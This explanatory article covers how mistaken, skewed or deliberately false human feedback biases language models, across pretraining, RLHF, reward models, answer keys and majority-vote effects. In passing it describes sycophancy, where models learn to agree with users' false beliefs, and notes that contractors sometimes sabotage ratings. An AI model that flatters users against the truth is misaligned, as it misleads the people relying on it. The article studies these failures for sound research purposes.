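# How wrong or skewed teaching by many people biases language models

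## Who teaches a language model, and how their judgments become training data

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. ChatGPT and Claude both run on such models. Developers train them in stages, first on an enormous amount of existing text and then on material that people supply for training, such as sample answers, judgments of which of two answers is better, ratings from users, and solutions to exam questions. Anyone whose text, comparison, rating or answer key goes into this training is a teacher of the model. Teachers are sometimes mistaken, they may differ as a group from the people who will use the model, and some occasionally teach falsehoods on purpose.

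Developers disclose in general terms who teaches their models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than ten trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), some of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It also lists conversations with ChatGPT users, who can opt out, and material from vendors and experienced professionals, but gives no head count. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two of its Claude models mentions workers engaged through data-work platforms who select preferred answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour.

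The question "What is the capital of Australia?" can show how a judgment moves through the stages. The true answer is Canberra, and a popular false answer is Sydney. Let p be the share of teachers who prefer the false answer, so if 30 in 100 would pick Sydney, p is 0.3.

### From public text to a model that answers

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word of text that people wrote for other reasons. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of completing "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's first guesses are close to random. The training program then adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct next word slightly more probable. The text includes web pages, public forums and blogs, so people who post online teach the model too, usually without knowing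 it. The procedure doesn't check whether the text is true, so a page that calls Sydney the capital of Australia makes the model more likely to repeat that error. OpenAI says it filters out material such as hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that aggregate personal information, but its examples don't include ordinary factual errors.

The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that follows "What is the capital of France?" with a question about Germany. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026) divides post-training into imitation of demonstrations, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning against automatic checks.

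A demonstration is an example of a good reply to a question, which the model learns to imitate. Developers pay annotators to write demonstrations. Training works as it does in pretraining, except that the model learns to predict only the words of the reply, not those of the question. An annotator who writes "Sydney" directly raises the probability that the model will write "Sydney". By Lambert's account, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later assistants, used roughly 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million and took most of them from other models, such as GPT-4o. A model can then pick up a human mistake from another model that learned it earlier. Lambert observes that models can recover from some noise in their demonstrations if further training follows.

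### Comparisons and the reward model

People find it easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on this. An annotator sees two answers to the same question and marks the better one. In Anthropic's early interface, annotators marked their preference on an eight-point scale, but for training the researchers kept only which answer was preferred and discarded how strong the preference was.

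Lambert points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be false. The two answers may also be nearly identical in content. Lambert reproduces one such pair that ChatGPT once offered for comparison, which illustrates how noisy these data can be.

No developer can put every answer a model produces in front of a person, so developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model: a second language model, altered to output a single number that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. The usual method relies on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests between pairs:

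P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Let A and B be two answers to the same question, and let P be the probability that a judge picks A. The reward model gives the answers numerical rewards, r(A) and r(B), and their difference determines the probability through P = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 for A gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Adding ten points to every answer's reward leaves P unchanged because the difference stays the same. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. With Sydney as A and Canberra as B, the probability it has to match is p.

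The formula assumes that each answer has one underlying strength and that people's choices reflect it with some noise. An accidental click and a considered difference of opinion look the same in the data.

### Training against the reward

Once the reward model exists, it takes the annotators' place. The language model produces answers to a batch of questions, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, developers also subtract a penalty that grows as the language model departs from its starting behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the ideal outcome of that trade-off in this form:

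π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

Here x is the question, y is a possible answer, and π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y to question x. π_base(y|x) is the same probability before this stage. Although it is labelled "base", the starting model has usually already been trained on demonstrations. The reward for giving answer y to question x is r(x, y). The exponential function exp turns the reward into a multiplier on the old probability, which is how RLHF can enlarge a majority's mistake. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the total over all answers makes the probabilities add up to one.

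The remaining symbol, β, is the optimisation strength. At β = 0 the model is unchanged, and a larger β moves it further toward high-reward answers. Much of the literature, including Lambert's book, instead uses β for the weight of the penalty, so a larger β there means a smaller change. Practical algorithms only approximate the optimum.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. It uses the same comparisons to raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model. The shift in the language model's own probabilities serves as an implicit reward. DPO saves computation but does not correct errors in the comparisons, so an annotator who marked Sydney as the better answer still pushes the model toward Sydney.

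### Users, other models and answer keys

Ordinary users also teach models, through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that many chat products show beside each answer. Some products occasionally ask the user to choose between two answers. According to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company may train on a conversation if the user reports feedback through such a button or otherwise agrees to share it. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer rather than comparing two, and some training methods can use such ratings directly. The rating usually comes from the person who asked the question, and a user who believes Sydney is Australia's capital is a poor judge of an answer that says Canberra. Lambert raises the possibility of having someone else judge the answers to avoid sycophancy, which is agreement with a user's stated or implied belief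 even when it is false.

Some developers collect no new judgments. For example, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, describes reinforcement learning against an existing public reward model. Reusing a reward model keeps a project cheap and reproducible, but it also passes on that model's errors. Other developers ask a language model to make the comparisons, often giving it a written list of principles or a marking scheme to apply. The judging model also learned from people, so it can pass on human mistakes too.

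In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a fixed, rule-based program called a verifier replaces the learned reward model as the judge (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). For a mathematics problem, the verifier compares the model's final answer with a stored "correct" answer; for code, it can run tests. The training material described in *OLMo-Detect* included the mathematics problem collections GSM8K and MATH, along with instructions that a program can check.

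People still influence training indirectly, because someone wrote or approved the answer key. In the running example, the key holds either Canberra or Sydney, so p is no longer visible, and a wrong key rewards the wrong answer every time. Shapira and colleagues therefore treat a systematic bias under verifiable rewards as a fault in the specification, whereas a systematic bias in a learned reward reflects what the raters preferred.

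### Four kinds of faulty teaching

Random errors are mistakes that differ from teacher to teacher and have no common direction. For example, an annotator who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia might click Sydney by accident, while a colleague who believes the capital is Sydney might accidentally click Canberra.

A shared error is a mistake that many teachers make in the same direction. For example, annotators might pick Sydney as the capital of Australia because they assume the best-known city is the capital. Teachers can also share a bias that is unrelated to the subject of the question. Shapira and colleagues study raters who favour answers that agree with the questioner, which can affect any topic on which users hold false beliefs.

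A skewed group of teachers can distort a model even when each of them judges carefully. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists unrepresentative annotators and almost entirely English data as limits of InstructGPT. The annotators may have judged accurately what was polite or offensive in the circles they knew.

Coordinated false teaching is deliberately wrong feedback that one person or a group gives to change what the model says. For example, a group of users might agree to press thumbs-down whenever a chatbot names Canberra as Australia's capital and thumbs-up whenever it names Sydney.

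The noise rate, the fraction of labels in a dataset that are wrong, does not distinguish scattered mistakes from shared ones. A rate of 20 percent could come from slips scattered over all the questions, or from a misconception that leads everyone to answer the same fifth of them wrong. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while comparisons made by AI have little noise and more bias. This difference can only be relative, since Lambert also lists flattery, length and formatting among the biases that models pick up from human preference data.

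### When a teacher can be wrong

An annotator who prefers an answer naming Sydney as the capital of Australia is wrong. But annotators also judge tone, offensiveness and political restraint, where two people can disagree without either being mistaken. Whether a dissenting label counts as an error depends on what the annotator is meant to provide. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three accounts of that role: extension, evidence and authority.

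On the extension account, annotators apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. InstructGPT fits this account, since its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened applicants partly by agreement with their own labels. An annotator is wrong, on this account, when the designers would have chosen differently. This standard is clear, but it can count a true answer as an error. If the designers believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, an annotator who chose Canberra would be wrong by this standard.

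On the evidence account, annotators tell designers things the designers don't already know. When the target is a fact, such as the right dose of a medicine, annotators can be wrong in the everyday sense, and expertise is a reason to trust one over another. When the target is instead what a community thinks, for example about whether quoting an offensive word from a popular song is offensive, an annotator who reports a minority view has not made a mistake. However, an annotator asked to predict what most people think can still be wrong, and a pool of annotators who report accurately can mislead if it leaves out part of the community. Coyne places Anthropic's early RLHF work under the evidence account because the researchers let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter annotators by agreement.

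The authority account treats annotators as something like a small legislature. Their verdict counts because they represent the public, whether or not it matches an independent standard. Coyne suggests this account for questions such as whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. Although who won is a matter of fact, reasonable people disagree about the policy a chatbot should follow. The procedure can go wrong if the group is unrepresentative or a member presses the wrong button, but members who are outvoted have not made a mistake. One objection is that annotators answer to the company that hires them and so cannot have authority over it. Coyne replies that organisations do delegate power to bodies they created, as governments do with independent agencies. This reply works only if the company lets annotators decide independently, which it does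 not do if it removes them for disagreeing with its staff.

In practice, instructions often leave the annotator's role unclear. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne argues that such wording leaves annotators unsure whether to apply company policy, their own judgment or community standards. Two annotators may then disagree because they are answering different questions, which Coyne thinks may partly explain the low agreement that many projects report.

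A single verdict can also mix several standards. Suppose one answer is just "Canberra", and the other is a warm, well-organised paragraph about Sydney. An annotator asked for the "better" answer may choose the paragraph because they don't know the capital, or because they know it but prefer the writing. The recorded click is the same either way. Coyne recommends collecting separate judgments on separate qualities, each under the account that suits it. That costs more, and Coyne concedes that it leaves open how much each quality should count. In the running example, asking annotators only which answer is true settles what an error is. Everyone who marks Sydney is then mistaken, and p is the share of teachers who are wrong.

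## How often human teachers are wrong, and why

For a question like the capital of Australia, we can measure p by counting the teachers who choose Sydney. Most training data has no agreed answer, so researchers estimate error indirectly. They use software to flag suspicious labels, compare annotators with one another or with experts, or check whether the same annotator answers the same way twice. Their estimates range from under 2 percent to almost 50 percent, partly because these methods measure different things.

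### Labels that software flags

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the noise rate in five public datasets of preference judgments using Cleanlab, an open-source program for finding label errors. Cleanlab uses a classifier, a model that learns to predict labels from the text, and flags a recorded label as suspect when the classifier confidently predicts a different one. The estimated noise rate is the share of samples flagged.

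| Dataset | Source of the labels | Samples | Flagged | Estimated noise rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

NVIDIA's HelpSteer contains scores for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 supplied the scores. PKU-SafeRLHF contains safety data with ratings of how severe the harm is. HH-RLHF contains the comparisons from Anthropic's early RLHF work. SHP uses Reddit votes to infer which of two replies people preferred.

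Cleanlab may flag a sincere but unusual preference, such as one annotator's liking for long answers, as readily as an accidental click, so the figures include differences in taste as well as errors. These differences may explain much of the gap between the datasets, because HH-RLHF and SHP record which text people liked better overall, while HelpSteer's annotators scored defined qualities.

Pan and colleagues describe the top of the range as "severe corruption", but their method can't establish that. A classifier that had learned nothing about people's preferences would disagree with a two-way label about half the time. SHP's 47.77 percent is close to that, so it may largely reflect how hard Reddit votes are to predict.

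Cleanlab can also miss errors. Suppose 80 in 100 annotators prefer Sydney as the capital of Australia. The classifier learns to predict Sydney, so Cleanlab is likely to flag the 20 correct labels, which favour Canberra. A low figure like HelpSteer's shows that the labels follow a predictable pattern, but that pattern can include a widespread misconception.

A single noise rate also doesn't show how unevenly errors are spread across items. Pan and colleagues define the chance of a wrong label separately for each item, as ρ(x) = P(r ≠ r* | x), where x is a question with its answer, r is the recorded label and r* is the true one. A dataset with an average rate of 6 percent could have 1 percent of labels wrong on seven-eighths of its items and 41 percent wrong on the remaining eighth. Pan and colleagues expect higher rates for complex or ambiguous questions. Stored answer keys, including those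 for database-query problems, also contain errors.

### Agreement between annotators and with experts

An older measure is how often people agree when judging the same items. Two people choosing at random between two options would agree half the time. In 2022 the InstructGPT researchers reported that their annotators agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, and OpenAI researchers had agreed at about the same rate in an earlier project on summarising text. Anthropic reported in 2022 that its researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63 percent of the time.

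Under strong assumptions, an agreement rate implies an error rate. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, and two annotators make independent mistakes with the same probability e. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

An agreement rate of 73 percent then gives an error rate e of about 16 percent. If one of the two is an expert who is never wrong, the other's error rate is the share of cases where they disagree, so 63 percent agreement would mean crowdworkers were wrong 37 percent of the time.

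Agreement rates are not a reliable measure of how often annotators are wrong. Many comparisons have no single right answer, so annotators can disagree without either making a mistake. OpenAI's researchers agreed no more often than its annotators did, which suggests that lack of skill was not the only cause of disagreement. Agreement can also make a group look more accurate than it is, since two annotators who both wrongly believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia will agree every time the question comes up.

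### The same annotator, asked again

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested whether individual annotators gave similar items similar scores. They used two datasets of scores from 0 to 100. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot answers, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful requests are. The researchers used a language-processing program to find pairs of items with similar meanings that the same person had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

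By that standard, 136 of 683 pairs (20 percent) in PRISM were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36 percent) in PluriHarms. The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem because it comes from seven pairs of requests, and in four of these one request was more harmful than the other. On the other three pairs, in which both requests meant the same thing, 71 percent of annotators' paired scores were within 15 points of each other and 17 percent were more than 30 points apart.

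Ghafouri and colleagues then looked at whether inconsistency affected the verdicts on harm. When they split the PluriHarms annotators at the median level of inconsistency, the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 percent of requests. In their abstract, they describe the 13 points as the shift that filtering produces, but their analysis presents it as the gap between the two halves. Removing one half would move the overall average by half that gap, or about 7 points.

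The consistent annotators were not necessarily right. An annotator who believes that Sydney is Australia's capital will say so each time, and someone who gives every request 100 is perfectly consistent. People who score near the top of a scale also have less room to vary, which could account for part of the gap. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. Their finding that inconsistent annotators leaned toward leniency is more secure, and it means that these annotators' errors, if they are errors, would not simply average out. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of who was inconsistent, so screening applicants for those traits would do little to exclude such annotators.

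### Subjects the annotator does not know

An annotator who doesn't know Australia's capital, and has no time to look it up, has to guess or go by how the answer reads. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, drawing on TechCrunch's reporting on internal guidance, reports that contractors who rated Google's Gemini models used to be able to skip a question if they lacked "critical expertise", for example in coding or mathematics. In December 2024 Google reportedly told some of them to stop skipping specialised questions, and instead to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they did not know the field. One contractor objected that skipping had been meant to pass the task to someone better qualified.

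Google replied that raters also judge style and format, which takes no specialist knowledge. It added that the ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but, taken together, help it measure how well its systems work. If so, uninformed ratings would cause Google to misjudge how well its model works before they affected the model itself.

Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, had the same problem. OSNews quotes a Bloomberg investigation in which six contract workers described assessing Bard's answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without specific expertise. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reports that some of these contractors reportedly earned as little as $14 an hour.

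The broadest evidence comes from the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which the Alphabet Workers Union (2025) produced with the advocacy group TechEquity. Researchers surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. Of those surveyed, 46 percent said that several times a week or more, employers gave them tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Another 37 percent said this happened at least once a month, and only 13 percent said it never happened. The union campaigns for better conditions, and the survey recorded workers' opinions of their training, not mistakes in their labels.

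Recruiters now advertise up to $400 an hour for lawyers to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes programmers, investment bankers and journalists doing similar work through agencies such as Mercor and Surge, often on precarious terms. Lawyers should make fewer errors than other workers when grading legal answers, but agencies do not always assign work by expertise. A worker with a doctorate told the Communications Workers of America that a project had recruited experts in biology and then given them nearly the same tasks as everyone else. Another worker, a business specialist, said that a reviewer without that background had marked down their answer.

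### Hurried work and unclear instructions

Annotators can also make mistakes about things they know, or could easily check, if they are rushed. In the union's survey, 69 percent of workers had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. One worker described having five minutes to read an essay-length answer, grade it and write feedback. Another had to check whether YouTube videos broke the rules, and could be paid for only five minutes of work on a three-hour video.

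Paying annotators by estimated time gives them a reason to stop checking an answer before they have found an error. This may not affect a choice between "Canberra" and "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, which takes seconds. It matters more for a long answer that names the right capital but gets a date wrong in the ninth paragraph.

Workers also commonly complained about their instructions. When asked whether their employer clearly stated how it would judge their work, 14 percent of respondents called the measures completely clear, 50 percent somewhat unclear and 36 percent very unclear. A worker in Texas reported having to reach 97 percent accuracy using guidance that did not cover many of the answers that came up. A fact-checker in Florida said the instructions were revised three or four times in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions caused 75 percent of unusable work.

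Accuracy in such a system means agreement with the employer's instructions or with a reviewer. If the instructions are wrong, an annotator who follows them carefully will repeat the mistake. One set of guidelines can also reach many people. The Nation (2025) gives an estimate of up to 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten Google contractors.

### Confident writing mistaken for accuracy

When checking a fact takes effort, people may judge an answer by its tone instead. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). They had language models write answers in more and less assertive tones and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. The crowdworkers marked fewer factual errors in the more assertive answers, and comparison with expert annotations showed that this was partly because they overlooked some. The researchers also found that overall preference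 scores reflected factual accuracy too little.

The models in that experiment are now old, but the weakness it showed is in the human readers. Better models write more fluently, so the way an answer is written becomes a poorer guide to whether it is true. AI critics can also find errors that human reviewers miss. Besides being swayed by confidence, annotators tend to favour answers that agree with the questioner.

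Wording can affect how annotators judge danger as well as quality. In PluriHarms, one annotator gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same person gave 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's output by manipulating boron levels while suppressing its automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. The annotator may have scored the second as harmless because it reads more like an engineering task. In a small follow-up survey that changed only the surface wording of requests, about 13 percent of annotators gave inconsistent scores to the same content.

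### Fatigue and mood across a team

One tired annotator makes scattered mistakes, but a whole team working under the same strain might make similar ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose this hypothesis in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, along with an audit framework for testing it. They suggest that people who spend long periods with distressing material may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation, even where a more measured answer would be better.

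Let p₀ be the probability that a rater prefers the comforting answer under ordinary conditions. If a fraction f of the judgments come from raters under strain, and strain raises the probability by δ, the average in the data becomes:

p₀ + f·δ

With p₀ = 0.5, f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, the average is 0.53. Hiring more raters under the same conditions doesn't change this average, because their judgments contain the same shift.

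Raters who work under shared conditions also provide less information than their number suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgments of people in the same group. A standard formula from survey statistics divides the number of raters by 1 + (200 − 1) × 0.1, which is 20.9, so the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. This clustering makes any estimate from the data less certain, but it does not cause the shift toward comforting answers.

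These values are all illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report no measured effect of strain on preference labels and note that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators. Most evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, where workers review violent or abusive material. The union's survey suggests that other data workers may face similar conditions: 70 percent of respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content, and 62 percent said it offered no mental health support.

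Under the framework, a rater's preference for validating answers should grow with the total amount of distressing content the rater has seen. Testing this prediction requires records that companies keep private. A weaker test needs only dated labels. If preferences stay stable over time after the analyst accounts for topic, model version and changes in the instructions, the hypothesis loses support.

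### Answers from people who have no view

Annotators are usually expected to give a rating whether or not they have an opinion. Survey researchers have studied the consequences for sixty years. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when the same people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues were only weakly related. Ghafouri and colleagues call a response with no opinion behind it a "non-attitude", and point out that people's answers change markedly when a survey adds an "I don't know" option.

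The researchers looked for non-attitudes in PRISM by examining 44 cases in which an annotator had scored exactly the same question and answer more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator had rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases, or 57 percent, as non-attitudes because the content gave no plausible basis for a strong preference.

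In 14 further cases, the researchers thought the annotator had formed an opinion on the spot. For example, one annotator gave 87 and later 54 to the same neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. The answer might have seemed balanced on the first reading and evasive on the second. The researchers attributed four cases to mistakes in doing the task, such as careless reading, and one to a real but unsettled opinion.

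These percentages describe only contradictions that the researchers had already selected, so they don't show that 57 percent of all ratings are empty. The researchers also relied on their own judgment of what a person could reasonably have a view about when they sorted the contradictions. Inconsistencies persisted among annotators who had passed attention checks, which Ghafouri and colleagues cite against the simpler explanation of inattention. They accept that people have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, so the problem should be smaller for facts that annotators know than for judgments of tone, political neutrality or harm.

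### Undisclosed AI use and sabotage

Some annotators use AI to make their judgments. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media in September 2026, used leaked documents and an interview with one worker to describe hundreds of contractors who train OpenAI's models. They read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wants, and rate and criticise a set of replies. Eight days later, the site's *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that employers had dismissed several OpenAI contractors for using AI to do their work.

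The second report relies mostly on three anonymous contractors and some internal documents. All three contractors said the rules forbid using AI, and two said people had lost their jobs over it. One admitted to using AI and shared what they said was a termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, said its contracts prohibit using AI and that it removes anyone it catches. Mercor's reply makes it credible that some annotators use AI, but doesn't show how many.

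One contractor claimed to see annotators submit machine-written text "all the time", on projects that can involve more than ten thousand people. The number of dismissals is a poor measure of how common this is, because detection depends on a reviewer becoming suspicious. Reviewers had internal instructions to judge the overall pattern of a person's work and not to use AI-detection software, which the instructions described as unreliable. Signs included repetitive wording and very fast completion. An annotator who edits the machine's text and waits before submitting it would be harder to catch.

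Andrew Lauzon rated Google's models through the contractor GlobalLogic. In an interview quoted by the union, he said managers told raters to ask Gemini when they did not know something, because independent research took too long. If Gemini gave a wrong answer, every rater who asked could record the same mistake as a human judgment.

There is even less evidence of sabotage. A fourth anonymous contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes picked the worst answer on purpose to damage the training, and at other times paid no attention and chose at random. The contractor doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too. This account shows that individual sabotage is possible, but it can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

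### Which causes produce random errors and which produce shared ones

The division depends on whether annotators go wrong separately or in response to the same thing. Several causes therefore appear twice below.

| Random errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|
| Guesses about an unfamiliar subject | A common misconception about that subject |
| Slips and missed details under time pressure | The same shortcut under time pressure, such as trusting the longer answer |
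| Instructions that each annotator reads differently | Instructions that lead everyone to the same wrong verdict |
| One person's tiredness or bad mood | Strain across a team, if the rater-state hypothesis is right |
| Arbitrary scores from people with no view | Scores that lean one way, like the lenient harm ratings in PluriHarms |
| Clicking at random | Copying answers from the same AI model |

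Confident style causes shared errors, because every annotator who reads the answer sees the same assertive sentence. Deliberately choosing the worse answer doesn't fit well under either shared or independent errors. On a two-way question, a random click is wrong half the time, while a saboteur who can tell which answer is better is wrong every time. A few saboteurs acting alone mainly cancel out other people's correct labels. They would have to agree on a particular falsehood to teach it to the model.

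## When many people's errors cancel out and when they add up

Collecting more judgments removes random errors but not shared ones. The standard explanation comes from the mathematics of voting, and it applies to language models because a model that imitates many people learns how common each of their answers is.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet worked out how often a majority vote gives the right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states the result in modern terms. An odd number of people, so that there can be no tie, vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If every voter has the same probability of being right, that probability is greater than one half, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another, then the probability that the majority is right rises as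 the group grows and approaches 1.

If annotators come at random from a population in which a share p prefers the false answer, each is right with probability a = 1 − p. For n annotators:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) · a^k · (1 − a)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the n annotators are right. If five annotators are each right 60 percent of the time, independently of one another, the probability is 0.346 that exactly three are right, 0.259 that exactly four are, and 0.078 that all five are. The probability that a majority is right is the sum of these, about 0.68.

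| Each teacher's accuracy | One teacher | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, independent errors | 60% | 68% | 98% |
| 50%, independent errors | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40%, independent errors | 40% | 32% | 2% |
| 60%, but all repeat the same source | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A larger group does better when each annotator's accuracy, a, is above one half and worse when it is below. Adding two annotators can change the majority only if the existing group was split by a single vote, meaning that one annotator broke a tie among the others. Given such a split, the new annotators correct a wrong majority if the tie-breaker was wrong and they are both right, which has probability (1 − a)a². They overturn a right majority if the tie-breaker was right and they are both wrong, which has probability a(1 − a)². At a = 0.6 these probabilities are 0.144 and 0.096, so the new annotators help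 more often than they hurt, and at a = 0.4 the two probabilities swap.

The 40 percent row describes a popular misconception. If 60 percent of the population thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, a majority of 101 randomly chosen annotators will choose Sydney about 98 percent of the time, even if they have never spoken to each other. If every annotator holds the misconception, the majority will be wrong no matter how many annotators there are.

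### Why teachers who never meet still err together

Secret ballots stop voters from influencing each other, but they don't make the voters' errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this to common causes, such as evidence that all the voters have seen, concepts they all use, or a noisy room. Annotators' errors also have common causes, including shared instructions and the same confidently worded sentence on the screen.

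One repair is to consider each set of circumstances separately. Given the evidence that everyone saw, the remaining errors may well be independent. But some evidence is misleading, and on those questions the typical voter is right less than half the time, which breaks the theorem's other assumption. A later version of the theorem therefore no longer requires voters to be right more than half the time on every question, only that good circumstances outweigh bad ones in a precise sense. Under this version, majorities still become more accurate as the group grows, but they no longer approach certainty. Their accuracy instead approaches the share of cases in which the circumstances make voters more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the share in which both are equally likely.

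Suppose annotators are each right 70 percent of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 30 percent of the time on the rest, where a misconception is common. Across all questions, one annotator is right 62 percent of the time, a majority vote of 5 about 70 percent, and a majority vote of 101 80 percent. A million annotators would still get 80 percent, because extra votes on the misleading questions make the majority more likely to be wrong.

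### A model that imitates many people can outvote them

The pretraining objective produces something like a tally of the answers in the training data. A model that fits its data perfectly assigns each answer a probability equal to the share of the time its teachers gave it. If 60 percent of the relevant text gives Canberra as Australia's capital and 40 percent gives Sydney, the model assigns them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

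Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved that such a model cannot beat its best teacher if it draws answers at those rates. Its expected score is the average of its teachers' scores, which cannot exceed the highest of them. The proof assumes that all teachers answer the same mix of questions equally often.

The result changes when the program that picks the model's words uses a low temperature. Temperature, written τ, is a setting that controls how strongly the program favours the more probable options. In its usual form it changes the probabilities like this:

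P_τ(y) ∝ P(y)^(1/τ)

P(y) is the model's original probability for answer y. At τ = 1 the probabilities don't change, so Canberra stays at 0.6. At τ = 0.5 Canberra has about 0.69, and at τ = 0.1 about 0.98. As τ approaches zero, the program always picks the most probable answer, which is the one most teachers gave, so low-temperature sampling acts as a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula with the same limit. They prove that a low enough temperature makes the model outperform its best teacher exactly when always choosing the most common answer would do so.

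That condition can hold even with poor teachers. Suppose one teacher gives the correct answer one time in ten and otherwise guesses at random among ten answers, including the correct one. The correct answer turns up 19 percent of the time and each wrong answer 9 percent, so a model at low temperature is always right. Teachers can also make up for gaps in one another's knowledge. Suppose a geographer, a chemist and a lawyer each know their own subject and guess among four answers elsewhere. On a geography question, the three together give the correct answer half the time and each wrong answer a sixth of the time. If questions are split equally among the three subjects, each teacher scores 50 percent, while the model at low temperature scores 100 percent.

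The second example depends on people making different wrong guesses. If the chemist and the lawyer both believe that Sydney is the capital, Sydney gets two-thirds of the total probability. The model would still answer Canberra a third of the time at τ = 1, but never at low temperature. Lowering the temperature removes random errors, but it also makes the model repeat a majority's misconception more often.

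### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, where ratings measure skill. They trained models of 50 million parameters on games from a public archive of about a billion online games, using only players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models were given moves and results as text, but no board, rules or player ratings. Each model played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program.

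At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Most of the gain came from a limited number of positions. Compared with a temperature of 1, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6 to 29.6 percent. This fits the voting account. A weak player may play sensibly until one blunder, and if different players blunder in different places, the most common move in each position is usually sound.

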